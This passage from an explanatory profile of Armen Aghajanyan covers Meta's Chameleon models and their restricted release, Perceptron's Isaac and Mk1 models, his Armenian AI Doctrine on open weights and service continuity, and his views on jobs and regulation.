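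*Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) went further by giving each modality its own feed-forward blocks, normalisation layers and attention matrices. Tokens of all modalities still attend to one another, but the model needs no learned router because each token's modality determines which parameters process it. Aghajanyan was not an author, though several of his co-authors on MoMa were.

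With 7 billion parameters and Chameleon's training setup, the new design needed 55.8% of the compute a standard model used to reach the same performance. When the team added speech, it needed 37.2% of the compute to match the standard model's speech performance. It took 47.2% of the standard model's training time to match it on images and 75.6% to match it on text. Liang and colleagues also found a likely reason for the gains. In a standard model trained on text, images and speech, the internal representations of the three formed separate clusters, even though the model treated them all as tokens.

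*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* seems to contradict this, since learned routing beat a fixed division between text and images, but it compared eight learned experts with just one block for text and one for images. Lin and colleagues also found that one expert for each modality did worse on text than eight shared experts, and MoMa improved on both by using learned routing within a group of experts for each modality. Mixture-of-Transformers is harder to reconcile with the advantage of learned routing, because its fixed division beat a mixture with four learned experts, especially on images and speech. It also separated the attention matrices, which may explain the difference. Together, these results favour a shared sequence in which each modality has some parameters of its own, over sharing all parameters as the original Chameleon did.

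### What Meta released

Meta released both Chameleon models on 18 June 2024, a month after the paper. The download page labels the larger one 30B instead of 34B. The public versions accept text and images but produce only text. Meta (2024) said that it had tuned the models for safety but that "risks remain", and that it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time". It did not specify the risks, but hoped that the release would encourage researchers to design new ways to detect and reduce them.

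Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) allows people to use, change and share the models only for non-commercial research, and forbids them from enabling functions that Meta has disabled. "Open weights" describes the release more accurately than "open source", the term Tom's Guide used, because open source normally implies permission for commercial use. The released weights were also incomplete. Meta later used the freer Apache 2.0 licence for Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters released in August 2026, as Hugging Face reported in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

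In his reported X posts, which date from before the release, Aghajanyan does not mention the licence or the missing image output. The posts are not evidence that he supported or opposed Meta's decision.

### Whether withholding image output was justified

The main safety argument for withholding image output is that a company cannot take back published weights. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block requests, suspend users and fix mistakes. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards and use the model to make fake photographs or sexual images of real people. Meta could release the image component later, so waiting was the more cautious choice.

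How much harm the restriction prevented depends on what other tools were available. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, had been public since 2022, so people could already make harmful pictures. Chameleon's ability to follow a conversation and combine text with pictures could have added to the risk, but Meta published no evidence that it did.

The harm to research is clearer. Outsiders could not use the public version to test mixed answers, Chameleon's most distinctive ability. Meta released its evaluation prompts, but without image output nobody outside the company could use them to check the 60.4% and 51.6% results. Researchers also could not generate Chameleon images to test detection methods, which Meta itself hoped to see improve. Outsiders later restored image output, and *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) used one such version, Anole, to study models that produce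 pictures as steps in their reasoning.

The Centre for Future Generations, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggests that developers might limit some weights to verified users and approved purposes. Meta already required people to apply for access to Chameleon, so it could have offered the image component to selected research groups under stricter terms. Researchers outside Meta could then have checked the paper's main claims, though one of the groups might still have leaked the weights. The public evidence favors at least this much access over withholding the component from everyone, but Meta may have known of problems it did not disclose.

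## Perceptron and his views on open weights, regulation and the pace of AI, 2023–2026

Aghajanyan left Meta in late 2024, a few months after the company released Chameleon without image output. He wrote at the time that after nearly six years there he had "joined forces" with his FAIR colleague Akshat Shrivastava to build AI for the physical world, according to VentureBeat's *Perceptron Mk1 shocks with highly performant video analysis AI model*. The reported posts do not link his departure to the restricted release or give any other reason for it. Shrivastava, who had worked with him on MoMa, said Perceptron grew out of research on efficiency, mixed data and new model designs.

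Perceptron AI is based in Bellevue, Washington. Aghajanyan is its chief executive and Shrivastava is its chief technology officer. The company gives November 2024 as its founding date, although both founders appear in a state filing from 9 October. The company works on physical AI, which interprets sensor data from the real world and guides machines acting in it. Perceptron lists uses such as finding defects on production lines, reading gauges, clipping sports highlights and monitoring security cameras.

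### Isaac 0.1

Perceptron released its first model, Isaac 0.1, in September 2025. It has 2 billion parameters, accepts images and text, and can point to the part of an image its answer refers to. A user can ask what is broken in a machine and get the damaged part highlighted. A factory can also show it a few marked photographs of a defect, and the model will look for the same defect in new photographs without further training.

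Openflows' *Perceptron Isaac-0.1* (2026) lists two existing components: Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and SigLIP2, an image encoder from Google. This design is late fusion, although Aghajanyan predicted in 2024 that early fusion was the future. Cost is a likely reason, because few new companies could afford to train a model from scratch as Meta did with Chameleon.

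On the Hugging Face page for Isaac 0.1, Perceptron claims that the model matches or beats models over 50 times its size. fal makes a similar claim on its Isaac 0.1 page, but it offers the model to its customers, so it is not an independent tester. The claim is more plausible for pointing and locating objects than for general ability, since a small specialised model can beat a large general one at a narrow task. The Hugging Face page does not describe the training data.

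Perceptron called the model "open-source", but its file listing, *Isaac-0.1*, shows a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Companies had to buy a separate licence to use the model commercially. Isaac 0.2, a preview released that December, was the same size and added reasoning.

### Mk1

Perceptron launched Mk1, its flagship model for video, on 12 May 2026 after 16 months of development. The weights are closed, and customers pay to use the model over the internet. It can judge whether a basketball player shot before the buzzer by combining the ball's position with the shot clock reading. It can also list the times when an event occurs in a long recording.

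Mk1 takes in up to two frames per second and can hold about 32,000 tokens at once. At Chameleon's rate of 1,024 tokens per image, that would cover only 32 frames, or 16 seconds of video. Mk1 must use far fewer tokens per frame or skip most frames in longer recordings. In its launch material, Perceptron does not explain which, or give the model's size or training data.

Perceptron reported that its model scored 72.4 on RefSpatialBench, which tests whether a model can find an object from a description of its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from Anthropic, scored 2.2, possibly because it had little training in giving coordinates. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model came much closer to Perceptron's on other tests, scoring about 84.5 to its 85.1 on another spatial test and tying it at 41.4 on difficult questions about video.

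Price is the clearer advantage. Mk1 costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At eight input tokens per output token, that averages $0.30 per million, compared with nearly $2 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and about $3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Perceptron's own chart. A camera that runs all day produces many input tokens, so the difference could determine whether a factory can afford such a model.

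### Isaac 0.5

Isaac 0.5, from August 2026, also controls robots. It has 36 billion parameters and builds on a Qwen-family model. According to Perceptron's *Isaac 0.5*, the model was trained on three trillion tokens, including one million hours of general video and 100,000 hours of robot experience from more than 35 kinds of robot. It processes text, images, the robot's state and its earlier actions as one sequence, which makes its design closer to Chameleon's than Isaac 0.1's was.

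Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts, and a token can use from zero to eight of them. Text and image tokens share these experts, unlike in MoMa. To control a robot, the model can either produce movements as tokens from a list of 2,048, much as Chameleon produced images, or generate smooth movements with a separate diffusion network. It plans the next few movements while the robot carries out the current ones.

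General video contains no record of robot commands, so Perceptron also trains the model to predict what will change in a scene:

L = E[ℓ(g(o≤t), z_{t+Δ})]

Here o≤t is everything the model has observed up to time t, and g is its prediction. The target, z, is a compact description of the scene a little later, such as whether a hand has a firm hold on a cup. ℓ measures the error in one prediction, and E averages it over many examples. So the model can learn about grasping and contact from a video of a person washing dishes.

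Perceptron measured how far this video could replace teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by hand to record examples. To reach the same error in predicting robot actions, a model trained on 1,000 hours of general video needed about 5,900 hours of teleoperation, while one trained on one million hours of video needed about 28. On average, each tenfold increase in video cut the teleoperation required to about a sixth, and each hour of teleoperation saved took about 170 extra hours of video. This is worthwhile only because video is much cheaper to collect.

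Aghajanyan's 2023 work on scaling laws examined whether one kind of data can help a model learn another, and this result clearly shows that it can. It has the same weakness as the earlier work, because action error measures how closely the model predicts recorded movements, and a robot with a low error can still fail at its task. The 210-fold reduction applies at one chosen level of error, and some of it may come from the additional computation used for the video.

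By early September, people could download the weights. Perceptron's *Isaac-0.5* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Perceptron also published code for training, running and evaluating the model, but its list of released items does not include the video and robot recordings.

| | Isaac 0.1 | Mk1 | Isaac 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
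| Parameters | 2 billion | Not given at launch | 36 billion |
| Main use | Understanding images | Understanding video | Video and robot control |
| Weights | Open, non-commercial | Closed | Open, commercial use allowed |

Perceptron, Aghajanyan's company, has therefore become more open with its Isaac models while keeping its flagship model closed.

### The Armenian AI Doctrine

Aghajanyan's most detailed argument for open weights concerns countries rather than companies. He presented "The Armenian AI Doctrine" in Yerevan on 18 April 2026, according to the programme in Yerevan State University's *AI Conf 2026* (2026). ARKA's *AI Conf Armenia 2026 kicks off in Yerevan* (2026) called the event Armenia's largest AI conference. In *What Does Technological Sovereignty Mean for a Small State Like Armenia?*, Tovmasyan (2026) recounted the talk and a private conversation with Aghajanyan.

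He starts from the fact that Armenia has few highly skilled engineers, little public money and limited electricity. Frontier models, the most capable general models available, are getting more expensive to train and cheaper to use. He therefore thinks Armenia should rent frontier models for the hardest tasks rather than try to build its own, run open-weight models at home where it needs more control, and develop its own technology for AI in the physical world. That last field is also Perceptron's business, which gives him a commercial interest in recommending it as well as unusual knowledge of it.

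Aghajanyan accepts that Armenia will depend on foreign technology. He proposes a "continuity reserve" of trained staff, records of how each service works, and spare computing power, so that the country keeps enough freedom to adjust. If a foreign company cuts off access, he argues, an important service should be able to move to another model within about 90 days.

Some of the computing power already exists. Aghajanyan helped draft the original proposal for Yerevan State University's supercomputing project, which now has 64 Nvidia H100 chips. An open model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of at least 13 of these 80-gigabyte chips. The university could run a very large model in an emergency, but its researchers would lose much of the machine while it ran.

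### Moving a tax service to a new model

Armenia's State Revenue Committee already uses AI to find tax risks and irregularities in tax returns, the security expert Samvel Martirosyan said in JAMnews' *Armenia bets on AI development, but experts warn of lack of strategy*. If the committee used a foreign frontier model to read unusual returns and explain to an officer what looked wrong, the officer would check the explanation against Armenian tax law and decide whether to open an inquiry.

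If the foreign company ended access, officers would first have to go back to reading the returns themselves, starting with the most urgent. In the first two weeks, engineers could install an open-weight model on computers in Armenia. Over the next month they could fine-tune it on saved cases, each with the return, the old model's explanation and the officer's decision. They would then test it on cases left out of training and run it alongside the officers before relying on it in the final weeks.

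If the new model agreed with the officers in 90% of 300 cases, chance alone would typically shift that figure by about 2 percentage points. The test would reveal a serious loss of quality but might miss a small one. The officers had also seen the old model's advice when they decided, so a new model could score well by repeating the old one's mistakes.

Fine-tuning may be harder than the 90-day target implies. Tax inquiries have many branches, and Dennis and colleagues found LoRA unreliable on branching procedures. Engineers might therefore need full fine-tuning, which takes more computing power, or they could put the rules in the model's instructions instead of training it on them.

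The lack of records is probably a larger obstacle. Martirosyan said that nobody clearly knows how Armenian ministries use AI or what data they process, and that many senior officials use it individually. If an official pastes a document into a private chatbot account, the ministry has no record of it to use in testing a replacement. Martirosyan also argued that the government should use local models on controlled infrastructure. That would make switching easier, but the government would have to give up the frontier models that Aghajanyan wants for the hardest tasks.

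Aghajanyan also expects the main difficulty to be organisational. He wants a public-private body to lead the work, because separate institutions could run pilots that never become a working system. His test is whether, in five years, Armenia could still function better in Armenian if a major frontier company disappeared, no new open-weight model arrived for a year and the geopolitical situation changed. "Function better" would need a measurable definition before anyone could judge the result.

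### Access to frontier models

The doctrine assumes that companies will keep selling their best models. A November 2026 Axios article, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, gave reason to doubt this. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

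Such a decision would not necessarily interrupt Armenian services, because the companies could continue to sell their existing models. It could even make the 90-day switch easier. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best public ones and could catch up if the public models stopped improving. But Armenia would fall further behind the companies and countries with access to the internal models. A continuity reserve would not help with that, because the doctrine protects a country much better from losing tools it already has than from being refused new ones.

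The current gap of some months is small enough for the plan to work for many routine services. A model that was among the best in the spring can probably still sort tax returns in the autumn. The loss would be greater for the hardest problems, so Aghajanyan's plan uses frontier models for those. Tovmasyan notes that the real problem would come if the gap grew too wide.

Open weights also leave Armenia dependent in other ways. The best open models are Chinese, and Armenia's new data centre needed United States export licences for its Nvidia chips. If relations with either country get worse, a model Armenia has already downloaded will keep working, but Armenia may not get newer models or the chips to run them.

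### Open weights and misuse

The doctrine's case for open weights is based on national autonomy, since nobody can take a downloaded model away from Armenia. The main safety objection is that criminals could also keep any model they download. In Tovmasyan's account, Aghajanyan does not discuss this objection. Perceptron says it published Isaac 0.5 because open models are "essential to robotics progress", which does not address misuse.

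The autonomy argument would support a narrower policy than publishing everything. Armenia needs copies of capable models that it can run and adapt, and a developer could provide these to governments under contract without releasing them to the public. But a small country would then need permission from the developer, and perhaps from the developer's government, which is the kind of dependence the doctrine is meant to limit. Public release avoids this but gives everyone else the same freedom, and how risky that is depends on the model. For Perceptron's models, surveillance is a more obvious concern than help with building weapons, and the company advertises security cameras as a use.

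### Jobs

Aghajanyan's broader predictions come mostly from his interview with Itel.am in about 2023. He compared AI to the arrival of the internet and expected rapid change in programming, biology, robotics and defence. He said that GPT-4 could already replace part of the workforce and that "most of the service stuff is going to disappear very soon". He argued that Armenia's tech industry should therefore move into "deep tech", such as machine learning and biotechnology, rather than grow into a service economy like India's.

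Three years later, most service work has not disappeared. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits his warning for one group of workers, but according to the paper's title, displacement was not widespread. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). In Canada, hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

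Neither study covers Armenia, and Aghajanyan was thinking mainly of technical services sold abroad. In a May 2026 EVN Report article, Ani Toroyan names AI as one of three shocks to Armenia's tech jobs, along with a fall in venture capital and the effects of the Russia-Ukraine war. Aghajanyan's concern about the sector was reasonable, but "very soon" was too early for service work as a whole.

By 2026 he was emphasising the benefits. The doctrine assumes that AI will let each Armenian worker produce 1.25 to 1.6 times as much, and he told Tovmasyan that for some government decisions the gain could feel "closer to 10". The two positions are compatible. If output per worker rises by 25% to 60% and total output stays the same, a country needs 20% to 38% fewer workers. Whether people lose their jobs depends on how much more work there is to do, and a government short of skilled staff may have plenty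 of extra work for them.

### Regulation and the pace of progress

When Itel.am asked whether regulation could counter these economic threats, Aghajanyan answered, "Regulations are not going to work." He argued that companies will move to places that protect them. Because the question was about economic threats, his answer is not evidence of his view on rules against dangerous uses of AI. He praised Israel and Japan for letting developers train models on whatever data they want and said he would start a company in such a place, though he later started one in Washington State.

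The argument works best against strict rules in one small country, which a company can easily leave. It is weaker against a large country that controls something developers need. The United States, for example, affects who can build and run large models by deciding who may buy Nvidia's most advanced chips. Armenia could not have gone ahead with its new data centre as planned without US permission to buy them.

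He also said that "progress can't be stopped" and that people have always adapted to it. By contrast, Aravot's *Դարիո Ամոդեյը կոչ է անում դանդաղեցնել առաջատար արհեստական բանականության զարգացումը* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI in September 2026. According to the article, AI is advancing so fast that current systems are starting to help create the next generation. If so, adapting afterwards, as people did with earlier technologies, becomes riskier, because the time between generations keeps getting shorter.

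Amodei's call does not refute Aghajanyan, since asking for a slowdown is much easier than achieving one. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its competitors could continue, which is similar to his point about companies moving to friendlier countries. An agreement covering all the leading developers would avoid this problem, and it would be easier to enforce because they need huge numbers of advanced chips. Progress has continued since 2023, as he expected, but no government has yet seriously tried to stop it, so his stronger claim that it cannot be stopped remains untested.

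The 2023 interview, Tovmasyan's account of the doctrine and his reported posts contain no predicted date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work).
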